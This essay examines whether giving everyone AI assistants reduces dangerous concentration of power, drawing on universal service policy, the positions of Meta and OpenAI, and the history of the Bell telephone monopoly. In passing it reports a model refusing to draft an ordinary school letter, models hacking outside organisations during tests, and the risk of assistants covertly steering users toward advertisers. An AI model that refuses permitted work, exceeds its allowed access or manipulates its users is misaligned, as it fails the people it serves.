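# Does Universal Access to AI Assistants Reduce Dangerous Concentration of Power?

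## Universal service and concentration of power: what the two terms mean

Universal service is the policy aim that nearly everyone can get a basic service of set quality at an affordable price. Governments have pursued it for the post, the telephone and electricity for more than a century, and more recently for broadband. Meta and OpenAI now make a similar-sounding promise about their AI assistants and add a political claim, that power will not gather in a few hands if everyone has a capable assistant. Whether that follows depends on what "access" and "power" mean, and people use both words loosely.

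### What universal service includes

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes universal service as a set of public-interest measures that give everyone essential services at a specified quality and an affordable price. Regulators usually break this into parts. *The revised SADC toolkit on universal access funding* (Edmunson, 2025), a guide for southern African regulators, reprints the definitions those regulators adopted in 2021. Availability means that people can readily get the service wherever they live. Affordability means that price does not keep them from using it. Quality means that a subsidised village gets the same standard of service as a well-served town. Accessibility means equal treatment of all customers, though the ITU uses the word for designs that people with disabilities can use.

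The required quality is often modest. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), each member state defines adequate broadband, taking into account the bandwidth that most of its consumers already have. The connection must be able to carry online government services, internet banking and standard-quality video calls, according to *electronic communications laws*, a plain-language summary by the European Commission. This typically requires about 10 megabits per second in practice, according to the Commission's *Report on the functioning of the European Electronic Communications Code* (2026). The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* defines universal service as "an evolving level" of service. When American regulators update it, they must consider, among other things, whether a service is essential to education, health or safety and whether a substantial majority of households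 have already chosen to buy it.

So on both sides of the Atlantic, the guaranteed minimum tends to follow what most people already have. American law also calls for access to advanced services in every region, but the list of services that qualify for support depends largely on what most households already use. A universal service policy can therefore succeed completely while a small group has something far better than everyone else. This hardly matters for broadband, but it could matter a great deal for a technology whose best versions might give their holders a decisive advantage.

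Some countries start with a weaker goal. The World Bank's *Telecommunications Universal Access / Universal Service* distinguishes universal access, which means public facilities such as payphones and community internet terminals, from universal service, which reaches individuals and their premises. Mozambique's policy includes both, as Edmunson describes. It aims for a public access point within five kilometres of every population centre in the short and medium term, and a direct connection for every family in the longer term.

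Universal service is made binding by a universal service obligation, a legal duty on a supplier to serve all customers in an area on set terms, including those who cost more to serve than they pay. The service need not be free. European consumers pay for basic broadband, and the law concerns whether those on low incomes can afford it. A company that gives a product away without such a duty can stop whenever it likes.

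Universal service does not require a monopoly either, although the two often went together in telephone history. The same chapter of American law that provides for universal service forbids states to bar any firm from offering telecommunications. When a European government appoints a supplier to guarantee coverage, it may not rule out any firm in advance, and it may appoint different firms for different areas. The supplier can be a private company, and the government can cover its net cost from public funds or spread that cost among all providers. Nine EU member states had appointed such suppliers by the time of the Commission's 2026 report, and even those had imposed few obligations. Commercial networks already reached nearly everyone at basic speeds.

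### Assistants, models and compute

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns inputs such as a question into outputs such as an answer. An AI assistant is a product that uses a general AI model to answer questions or carry out tasks for a user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include a chat window and content filters. The supplier can change either one, and users may not know which has changed.

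Some definitions of an assistant are narrower. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) quotes Gabriel and colleagues, who define an assistant as a system that plans and carries out actions on the user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Products have been moving in that direction. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, which keep working on a user's goals between conversations, draw on the user's other applications and consult the user on consequential decisions.

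A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training computation, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. Anyone who promises the best AI to everybody therefore has to renew that promise with each new model, and a company can keep it for years and then stop.

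An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, so others can run and alter it without its maker. Open source is a stricter label. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for models that come with essentials such as code, training data and documentation, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them, though they note that people still disagree about exactly what the label requires. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train or run a model. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

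### Four kinds of access

"Access to AI" can mean using a model, being able to switch to another, holding a copy, or having a say in what its maker builds, releases or changes. People who use a model benefit from it for as long as the supplier provides it. Being able to switch protects them from a supplier who raises prices or worsens the service, if a decent alternative exists and moving to it is easy. People who hold a copy can keep using the model if the supplier withdraws it. Having a say lets people influence a decision before the supplier makes it.

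Four people show how far these come apart.

| | Use | Switch | Hold a copy | Have a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone subscriber in a town with one company | Yes | No | Not possible | Indirectly, through a regulator |
| Member of an electricity cooperative | Yes | Usually not | Only by owning a generator | Yes, a vote for the board |
| User of a free chatbot | While the supplier offers it | Yes, at some cost | No | No |
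| Person running an open-weight model at home | Within the limits of their own computer | Yes | Yes | Over their own copy only |

A telephone subscriber can call anyone on the network but has no other company to switch to. A rival would help only if the two networks were interconnected, meaning that customers of one could call customers of the other. Otherwise, switching would mean losing the ability to call everyone who stayed on the old network. Subscribers do have a little influence through public bodies. When Congress set up a board in 1996 to recommend which telephone services deserved support, it reserved a seat for a consumer advocate.

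The members of a utility cooperative own it together and elect its board, normally with one vote each. They usually cannot change supplier, since a second set of poles and wires would be wasteful. One vote among thousands has little influence, but members acting together can replace the people in charge. Chatbot users have no such right, however many there are.

Chatbot users are in nearly the opposite position. They can open an account with a rival in a minute, but switching gets harder as the assistant accumulates memory and connections to their other applications, which may not transfer. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) describes the arrangement as a lease in which users get access and the owner keeps control.

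People who run an open-weight model at home don't depend on a provider for access to it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them. Rehak argues that models for self-operation leave the situation as it was, because their users lack the other ingredients needed to create such a system. That seems too strong, since even people who could never train a model still have one that nobody can take away or alter without their knowledge. Rehak's point does hold for the next model, because its maker alone decides whether to release the weights, and for any model too large to run on the user's own computer.

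Researchers have made similar arguments about the word "democratisation". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) notes that AI research has often presented democratisation as a matter of access, with criteria such as affordability and fairness. In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues (2023) found that the word can mean spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, or its governance. They treat governance as the meaning that ultimately matters, since the other three are good only insofar as they match the interests and values of the people they affect. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) similarly considers AI democratic when collective decisions, made on some footing of equality, substantively shape its development and governance, a standard that making AI open and accessible does not meet.

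Giving the public more say over AI can also conflict with giving more people use of it. A public with real influence over AI might decide that a particular model is too dangerous for general release. Seger and colleagues allow for this, so the four kinds of access should not be treated as levels that each include the one below.

### Concentrated markets, unequal wealth and dangerous power

Market concentration is the share of a market's sales that goes to its largest firms. Competition authorities often measure it by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. High concentration is a common sign of market power, a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing most of its customers to rivals, though either can exist without the other.

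Unequal wealth means that income and assets are spread unevenly among people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens by describing how unequal the world already is, with more than 800 million people living on less than $3 a day and almost six billion living in countries without free and fair elections. It adds that power is still substantially spread out, since more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Great fortunes buy influence, but a billionaire in a working democracy can still lose a lawsuit, have to pay a new tax or back a losing candidate.

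Dangerous concentration of power is a state in which a few people can override most others and can no longer be effectively opposed or removed. Stead and Hobbs define its extreme, AI-driven form, starting from the sociologist Max Weber's view of power as the likelihood of getting one's way despite resistance. Their definition has three parts. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. Those who hold it must use it to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must become entrenched, in a "self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

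Entrenchment is the most important part of the definition. A government that passes hated laws and then loses an election doesn't meet it, even though it exercised a great deal of power. The scale of the majority is less settled. Stead and Hobbs mean global disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours uses an even stricter standard, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, seizing one government would be only a step towards a dangerous concentration of power. But the people living under that government would already be in danger, which is a reason to prefer the broader wording.

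Malta shows that a concentrated market need not be politically dangerous. It has two nationwide broadband networks, and a market with only two suppliers scores at least 5,000 on the index above. The Maltese regulator proposed to regulate only one of the networks as dominant, and the European Commission vetoed the plan because the regulator had not taken account of competitive pressure from the other. The networks' owners might well overcharge, but the regulator oversees them, the Commission oversees the regulator, and none of them has the power to cancel an election. The safeguards against political danger are mostly outside the market.

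For the reverse case, suppose five AI developers have equal shares of the market for assistants and compete for every customer. The index stands at 2,000, prices are low and users can leave easily. Bengio and colleagues define a "race to the bottom" as competition that drives rivals to cut safety precautions, and these five would be good candidates for one. Market shares would also reveal little about what each developer keeps in-house. One of them might have exclusive access to a powerful model, with nothing comparable available to its rivals or the public bodies meant to check it. People have seized states with far less than a dominant position in anything. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Still, the same profile lists competition among the forces that could keep capabilities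 even, because rival firms would keep releasing better models to customers.

The access argument, the claim that giving everyone a capable AI assistant reduces dangerous concentration of power, therefore raises the questions of whether wide use makes users more powerful and whether it makes suppliers more or less powerful. Weber's idea of power is relative, so a gain for users does not by itself show that power has become less concentrated. Stead and Hobbs describe one route to extreme concentration in which a developer makes its AI widely available and captures almost all of the economic benefit. Every customer of that developer could become better off but less able to resist it. Wide use could also weaken suppliers if their income came to depend on customers who can easily leave, or if courts, journalists and rival firms gained enough from the same tools to hold them in check.

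## The argument that AI assistants for everyone spread power

Meta and OpenAI are the main advocates of the access argument, and both make AI assistants. Their interest in the conclusion is a reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't make the conclusion false. The two companies use similar slogans for rather different claims.

### Who makes the argument

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made this argument briefly in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in July 2026, which the Washington Examiner covered in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He made it in full on 10 August in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He expects people to be using superintelligence, meaning AI that goes beyond human ability, within a few years. He thinks no single system could be good for everybody, because people hold conflicting values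 and the system would have to favour some of them. He concludes that safety must come from a balance of power among many people, each with their own AI agent.

On the same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model that runs on a personal computer (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). The company also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a larger model, within weeks (Axios, 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

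In August 2025, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, proposed a "Right to AI". Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, compared AI with electricity and clean water, and wrote that nobody should be locked out of modern life because they can't afford AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper published in April, included this among its twenty ideas. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter piece, summarizes it in one line as treating access to AI as essential infrastructure by ensuring affordable, widespread availability and training. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critical essay, quotes the paper's comparison with campaigns to spread literacy and to bring electricity and the internet to remote places. OpenAI offered the twenty ideas as a starting point for discussion and had received more than 400 responses by June.

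*The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, an essay by a university librarian, describes this proposal as closer to a universal service than to a premium product. The comparison is limited because Lehane's op-ed names no supplier that would be legally required to serve anyone. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, objects that OpenAI's paper invites governments to subsidise access while the company becomes more deeply embedded in the economy.

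Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the political claim most directly in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that either a handful of companies will hold power in the future by controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it in a decentralised way. OpenAI prefers the second outcome and aims to give general AI to as many people as possible.

### The five premises

Neither company numbers the steps of its case. Put in order, they are:

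1. Nearly everyone will have an AI assistant.
2. The assistant will be about as capable as what companies and governments use.
3. It will serve its user and not its maker.
4. It will raise individuals' power relative to institutions.
5. Individuals strengthened in this way will check the powerful.

Wide use (premise 1) is the easiest to believe. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people. Lehane says most of OpenAI's users were already on free tiers in 2025, and OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* puts ChatGPT's reach at a billion people, about one in eight worldwide.

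Equal capability (premise 2) is harder to defend. Three thought experiments in the Meta essay depend on it. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost any system, and one business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others. Zuckerberg argues that if everybody had the same capability, courts would be fairer, computer systems more secure and markets more dynamic. But he makes an exception for the police and the military. He writes that they will have more compute, which will get them more intelligence from the same models, and in some cases more advanced models as well. Most people would want them to have that advantage over terrorists, but it also means that, under Zuckerberg's own plan, the institutions best placed to seize power by force would have more capability than everyone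 else.

Assistants will serve their users (premise 3) only if their makers build them to. Zuckerberg defines alignment, the field's word for making AI act on the right goals, as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". He complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Meta's agents would have a private mode that hides a user's information even from Meta. He argues that people won't trust agents that act against them, so if billions come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers must have solved the alignment problem.

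That inference is weak. People keep using products that serve them imperfectly when the alternatives are worse, and someone who asks an assistant for a hotel can't easily tell whether it left out a better one. A commentary in Tech Policy Press raises this problem about Meta's free versions, since advertisers could pay to have an assistant steer its user towards their products. A more basic problem is that an assistant nobody controls serves neither its user nor its maker. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds the systems, even though recent models have hacked outside organisations during tests and their makers struggle to constrain them.

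Individuals can become more capable without gaining relative power (premise 4). Zuckerberg predicts that each person will become more capable of shaping the future, which could be true even if institutions gain far more. He comes closest to addressing relative power when he discusses jobs. He concedes that workers will have a hard time if automation advances faster than individuals' abilities, but says employment could hold steady or grow if individuals keep up. He leans towards the better outcome, citing "recent statistics" that he doesn't identify. He doesn't discuss bargaining power. An employer who needs fewer workers has less to fear from a strike, so a person could gain an excellent tutor and still lose bargaining power at work. Trajano, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a related point about Southeast Asia, where infrastructure, skills and institutions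 will help determine who benefits from the same technology.

Premise 5, that stronger individuals will check the powerful, gets the least argument. Zuckerberg writes that empowered people "naturally compete and check each other" and that they check businesses and governments too. In practice people have mostly restrained governments and large companies by acting together, through elections, courts, unions and the press. Good assistants might make that easier, for example by helping tenants of the same landlord find one another and draft a joint complaint. But they might also leave people pursuing separate goals instead of acting together.

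### Where Meta and OpenAI differ

OpenAI does not promise the public the best models. In its industrial policy paper, it accepts that some systems may need controls for safety, and argues that broad participation "should not depend on access to the most powerful models" (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). On this view, people need AI that is useful and affordable, protects their privacy and gives them more agency. Lehane had made the same distinction in his op-ed the previous August.

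Zuckerberg sees restricting access to powerful models as the danger. His worst case is a leading laboratory that trains such models and keeps them for itself, however responsible its reasons, because no other system could then check it. So the two companies disagree about premise 2, which the rest of Zuckerberg's case depends on.

They also disagree about whether access is enough. Altman's first principle, which he calls democratization, is to give everyone access and to make key decisions about AI through democratic processes, not leave them to AI laboratories alone. The twenty ideas include formal worker input into how employers use AI, legal limits on government use, representative public input into the design of AI systems, and a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share of the returns. Zuckerberg's solution is broad distribution, though he also supports some oversight.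 Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them, but he offers the people who use the models no role in those decisions.

Zuckerberg wants laboratories to give governments training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could then use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before its public release. He wants this collaboration to stay flexible and warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. OpenAI has moved towards supporting binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements, independent assessment and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

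The companies also have different plans for distributing compute. Meta would give everyone a free version and sell additional compute through what Zuckerberg calls a "dynamic auction mechanism", which he says will guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what bidders will pay, which depends on how much money they have. A hospital chain could outbid a patient who is suing it. Altman talks about putting systems "with a lot of compute power" into everyone's hands and suggests that governments may need new economic models to share the gains, but he doesn't say how OpenAI would ration compute when demand exceeds supply.

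These choices give the two versions different weak points. OpenAI gives up equal capability, so its version depends on democratic control over whoever holds the strongest models. Zuckerberg proposes few other restraints on the powerful, so his version depends on equal capability.

### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg's lawyer example is precise enough to test with arithmetic. Suppose each side's chance of winning a case equals its share of both sides' total resources, so that a side with resources *a* against an opponent with *b* wins with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). Economists use formulas of this kind to study lobbying and lawsuits. If a tenant brings 1 unit of legal work and a property company brings 9, the tenant's chance is 10%. AI's effect on that chance depends on how it changes each side's resources.

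| What changes | Tenant | Company | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Only the company gets an AI lawyer worth 100 | 1 | 109 | 0.9% |
| AI multiplies both sides' resources by 100 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Both get an AI lawyer worth 100 | 101 | 109 | 48% |
| The tenant adds 100 and the company adds 1,000 | 101 | 1,009 | 9% |
| The company adds 1,000 and the tenant goes without | 1 | 1,009 | 0.1% |

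Zuckerberg's conclusion holds in the fourth row, which is the case he has in mind. Both sides get the same new lawyer, and the lawyer matters so much more than their old resources that the original gap almost disappears. Exclusive access, in the second row, is as bad as he fears.

The other rows are less encouraging. If AI multiplies what each side already has, for instance by making a law firm's existing staff and archives a hundred times more productive, the tenant is no better off. In general, the weaker side gains only if its share of the new resources is larger than its share of the old ones. The tenant started with 10% and gets half of the new resources when both sides have identical AI lawyers. But when the company adds 1,000 and the tenant adds 100, the tenant gets only about 9% of the new resources and ends up in a slightly weaker position than at the start.

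So premise 2 has to hold in a strong form. The tenant's assistant must be comparable with the company's, and the company must be unable to buy many times more of the same assistance. Meta's auction would let the company buy that much more. OpenAI's version could also leave the tenant outmatched if the tenant has an ordinary model and the company has a much better one, although OpenAI could answer that courts and legislatures should correct the imbalance.

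The same row also bears on premise 4, because it shows that capability can rise while power falls. A tenant with 101 units has about a hundred times as much capability as before, but less power relative to the landlord. If the tenant refused the assistant, their chance would drop to 0.1%, as the last row shows, so tenants would have good reason to sign up and to value the service highly. Widespread use and high satisfaction would therefore not show that tenants had gained power over their landlords.

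The formula leaves out the merits of the case, and under it extra resources always help. Real cases have a limited number of good arguments, and courts restrict the length of filings and hearings. If resources beyond about 110 units were no use to a lawyer, most of the company's extra thousand would be wasted and the tenant's chance would stay near 48%. This is the best defence of Zuckerberg's example, and it may well be right for ordinary disputes. It works less well for politics, where a campaign can nearly always buy more advertising and a security service can watch more people.

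The argument also depends on the tenant's AI lawyer working for the tenant. Someone who sued Meta with the help of Meta's own agent would have reason to wonder whether it was working for them, and making the agent more capable would not settle the question.

Zuckerberg himself worries about unequal resources when he discusses AI systems that improve their own design. He writes that such a system might get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. A laboratory that had one and held 2% of the world's compute would then have the equivalent of 200 units, against 98 for everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's individual goals. That would keep the balance only as long as those companies chose to honour the commitment.

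### Access to an assistant and control over it

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, raises the objection closest to Zuckerberg's own outlook. According to Shimabukuro's survey of reactions to the essay, Goertzel shares Zuckerberg's goal but rejects his plan. A balance of power among the users of a system is different from a balance of power over the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, Meta still holds power over the system, even though everyone has access to it. Goertzel calls this "home ownership in a company town." He also points out that the essay's "everyone" has exceptions, such as export controls and privileged access for American defence and intelligence agencies.

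Meta's best reply is its open-weight models, since someone who runs Muse Glimmer on a home computer does not depend on Meta the way residents of a company town depend on the company. That reply applies only to models that are small enough to run at home and that Meta chooses to release, and Zuckerberg promised only "some" open models. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with him that open models matter, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's, and he wants as much competition as possible. Zuckerberg also says that the balance of power would be better with several leading labs whose models have different values.

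Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, argues in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026) that equal access to an agent is not equal power, because the owners of the data centres still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. Personalisation can create "an illusion of decentralization", in which each person appears to be in charge of an agent that somebody else runs. Auctions make this worse because they allocate by purchasing power rather than need.

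Zuckerberg can answer part of this. The free tier would give everyone a minimum level of access, the private mode would limit what Meta knows, and the directors' new powers would limit what he can release alone. But Meta could withdraw its promise of minimum access. Zuckerberg also acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, and a founder who controls the votes can replace directors who oppose him. Brandtzaeg cites a recent case from New Mexico to show why outside supervision matters. A jury there found that Meta had deceived people about how safe its platforms were and had made it possible for others to exploit young users sexually, which led to a $375 million penalty. A judge later ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm.

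Brandtzaeg's deeper objection is that climate change, pandemics and war require people to decide and act together, and that giving each individual a more powerful assistant will not produce that. It might even make people rely less on one another, a shift that Brandtzaeg and colleagues call "AI individualism". The objection directly challenges premise 5. Zuckerberg's best answer is that people's values conflict, so a society needs a way for many of them to coexist, which competing agents would provide. That works for choices people can make separately, such as how to educate themselves or what business to start, but not for choices that bind everyone, such as whether a company may release a dangerous model. Altman's call for democratic decisions answers Brandtzaeg's point better than anything in Zuckerberg's essay.

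The AI news site The Decoder points out in *Sam Altman outlines five principles* that Altman never presents many competing providers as an alternative to concentration. He contrasts a few companies that control superintelligence with a public that can use it, which allows OpenAI to remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. Of the four kinds of access, he offers use and a degree of say, but does not mention switching.

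Lehane's 2025 op-ed covers what Altman left out. It calls for easy switching, common standards that let AI tools work together, and a right for users to carry their data and preferences to another service. It also asks policymakers to eliminate exclusionary practices. This is a good answer in principle, and the measures could limit OpenAI's power over its own customers. But the op-ed criticises OpenAI's rivals, the "Big Tech platforms" that favour their own products, and doesn't commit OpenAI to a format or date for letting its own users leave with their data.

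### Whether the companies will accept checks

In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Paul Nemitz (2026), a former senior European Commission official, compares OpenAI's words with its lobbying. He recalls that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of advanced models to have safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Nemitz also cites an investigation by two campaign groups, which found that OpenAI and other large companies had helped to weaken the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's industrial policy paper relies on voluntary cooperation and, according to Nemitz, never mentions antitrust enforcement. The New Deal reforms it invokes were binding laws, which labour movements won despite industry resistance.

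OpenAI's best reply came five months later, in Lehane's September 2026 statement. Lehane called for mandatory federal rules, endorsed four more California bills, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the measures it now supports, a change he attributed to a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier laboratories currently set most of their own rules for the most serious risks. The statement answers much of the complaint about safety legislation, at least as far as OpenAI's public positions go. Salvaggio, who makes the same complaint about SB 1047, allows that OpenAI may have objected more to regulation by a single state, or to the bill's details, than to its aims. In June, OpenAI (2026) had backed federal rules that would override state laws on the same frontier risks, so the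 strength of the eventual federal law matters a great deal.

Nemitz's point about antitrust still stands. The September statement says that safety rules should not weaken competition or entrench established firms, but it proposes nothing to reduce the market power those firms already have. A laboratory could meet every safety requirement on Lehane's list and still own the assistant that most people use.

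## How the telephone reached most Americans while Bell became a monopoly

AT&T, the company that grew out of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents, also promised to serve everyone. Its president coined the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service" in 1907. By the mid-1920s competition between local telephone companies had ended almost everywhere, and by 1970 nearly nine in ten American households had a telephone. Telephones spread fastest in the years when AT&T had the most competition, but in the 1970s AT&T credited the regulated monopoly with getting telephones into most homes, and many historians and policymakers have agreed.

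### Competition after 1894

From 1880 to 1894, patents made it illegal for anyone but Bell's companies to supply a telephone. Bell enforced the patents even where it offered no service. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997), a history of early telephone competition, describes John Crump, an Indiana farmer who bought telephones from Canada in the 1880s to link his house with a tenant's. Bell had no line near the farm, but its agents confiscated the telephones.

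In 1895 the United States had about 252,000 telephones, or 0.36 for every 100 people, according to *Universal Service in Telephone History* (Mueller, 1994). Businesses had nine-tenths of them. Rural areas had 62% of the population but only 3% of the telephones. Bell's managers had modelled their business on the telegraph, which linked businesspeople in the main commercial cities, and they did not expect much demand from farms and homes. Cost does not explain the neglect, because small-town exchanges cost less per subscriber than large ones. Operators connected every call by hand at an exchange, the office where subscribers' lines met, and the cost per subscriber rose as an exchange grew.

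The last patent on Bell's original invention expired in January 1894, and new companies, known as independents, started up at once. More than a thousand commercial independents that opened between 1894 and 1898 were still operating in 1902. They began mostly in midwestern towns that Bell had ignored, built short lines to neighbouring towns, and then used those connections to win customers in the cities. In Michigan, 36 of Bell's 39 exchanges had a direct competitor by 1899. By 1907 the independents had 49% of the country's telephones.

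Bell refused to connect its lines with those of independent telephone companies. Late in 1894 the manager of an independent exchange in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, asked Bell for a line so that his customers could call Lexington, about thirty miles away. Bell's head office turned down all such requests. The law favored Bell, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1886 that railways had to serve the public without discrimination but did not owe the same duty to other carriers.

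The independents soon took the same position. In 1896, an independent in Norwalk, Ohio, was suing for a connection with Bell when the state's other independents met and begged its representative to drop the case. They had exchanges in 75 small towns, many of which Bell did not reach. They thought that if the Norwalk company won, Bell could demand access to those towns too, and their customers would have less reason to stay.

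In 1907, J. W. Gleed of Bell's Missouri and Kansas company explained to Missouri legislators how a law forcing telephone companies to connect would help a small company at a larger rival's expense. If the small company's subscribers could each call 1,000 people and the rival's could each call 6,000, connecting the two would let everyone call 7,000. The small company's service would become seven times as valuable without the company spending anything, and the large company would lose its main advantage.

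Many cities therefore had two separate telephone systems, an arrangement known as dual service. Among cities with more than 5,000 people, the share with dual service rose from 2% in 1894 to 60% in 1904. Customers of one company could not call customers of the other, so about one subscriber in eight, usually a business, paid for both. Some towns were also unreachable because only a rival company served them. Mueller's *The Telephone War* (1989) gives the example of Louisville, Kentucky, where in 1914 a Bell subscriber could call nearby Taylorsville but not Lanesville, which had only an independent exchange.

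Dual service was a nuisance, and New York's Merchants Association complained in 1905 that it offered "either half service or a double price." But it also gave Bell and the independents a strong reason to expand. When two networks do not connect, each new subscriber makes the network they join more attractive than its rival, so a company may gain from signing up people whose payments barely cover the cost of serving them. Bell and the independents cut prices, put several households on one shared line, and courted farmers. Average monthly rates for local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900. Where an independent had taken many of its customers, Bell sometimes offered free service.

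The independents liked to cite Indianapolis, where a business paid Bell $72 a year in 1898 and could call 2,286 subscribers. After a competitor arrived, a business that subscribed to both companies paid $94 a year and could call 21,000. Having two subscriptions was a nuisance, but the business could call about nine times as many subscribers for 31% more money.

### What Vail meant by universal service

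Theodore Vail had managed Bell's business from 1878 to 1887 and returned as president of AT&T in 1907, when about half the country's telephones belonged to other companies. He set out his doctrine in AT&T's annual reports, which the company sent to thousands of newspapers and opinion leaders.

Vail wrote that a telephone with nobody at the other end is "one of the most useless things in the world." Its value grows with the number of people it can reach, and no one can predict whom they will need to call, so two unconnected systems give everyone worse service. Vail argued that only one company, or a group of companies under its control, could connect everyone reliably. He rejected connections between competitors because they would let small companies live off Bell's investment. In exchange for a monopoly, he would accept government regulation of prices and service.

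Mueller argues that Vail wanted a single network on which every subscriber could call every other, rather than today's aim of affordable service for every household. Nobody disputed in 1907 that telephones were spreading quickly, and Bell charged more than the independents, so a promise of cheap telephones for all would have been a poor argument for giving Bell control of the industry. The public debate was about split networks. Vail's instructions to his managers also fit this reading. In 1908 he told them to leave "more or less unremunerative" areas to independents, which could connect to Bell's lines if they did not compete with Bell.

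Some historians, including several with ties to AT&T, believe that the company aimed from the start to provide a telephone for everyone. The best evidence for their view in Vail's reports is his 1910 statement that "some sort of a connection with the telephone system" should be within everyone's reach. Mueller calls this vague and grudging, and his case against their view is strong. The statement does show that Vail considered how widely the telephone would reach, but he did not promise that Bell would build the lines or that households could afford them.

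Under a plan that accompanied the doctrine, Bell made it easier from October 1907 for non-competing independents to connect to its network by letting them keep telephones that Bell had not made. The share of these companies' telephones with a Bell connection rose from 25% at the start of 1907 to 81% three years later. Each company that joined was a loss to the independents who were trying to build a rival national system. In Ohio, Bell cut its long-distance prices to hurt the main independent long-distance company. Bell's traffic there rose by 53% and its revenue fell by only 12%, while its rival's owners decided to sell. Bell also bought competing exchanges directly.

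### What the government did between 1913 and 1934

Bell's purchases led to antitrust lawsuits and calls for public ownership. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of AT&T, wrote to the Attorney General promising that AT&T would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing independents, and let independents use its long-distance lines. These promises are known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

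The last promise changed almost nothing, though many accounts treat it as the moment when Bell opened its network. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and 95% of calls covered a shorter distance. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay an extra ten cents on every call. Its customers could call Bell's subscribers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no sizeable independent that used the offer.

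The promise to stop buying competitors mattered more. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) argues that the Commitment checked monopoly more effectively than most historians have thought. Mueller's yearly counts of cities with two systems partly support this. Sixty-six cities lost dual service in 1911 and 32 in 1912. The number fell to 16 or 17 a year from 1913 to 1915, then rose to 82 in 1916. The slowdown began before the Commitment, probably because Vail had put some purchases on hold in August 1912, but it continued for two years after the Commitment.

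The jump in 1916 came after the Justice Department started to approve mergers in which Bell and an independent swapped territories. Each deal left a city with one supplier, but the deals looked harmless because neither company ended up with more telephones than before. For example, Bell took Buffalo, and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Local business groups and officials often supported these deals. In 1917, Kentucky's voters amended the state constitution to allow telephone mergers, with 63% in favour.

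In 1915, Los Angeles voters decided by 63,194 to 14,921 to make the city's two telephone companies exchange calls. But a city engineer had already estimated that operating the connection would cost $500,000 to $600,000 a year, about a third of the companies' combined revenue, and had recommended a merger. The city then refused to renew Bell's franchise unless the companies merged. A Bell-owned company took over the whole service in May 1917.

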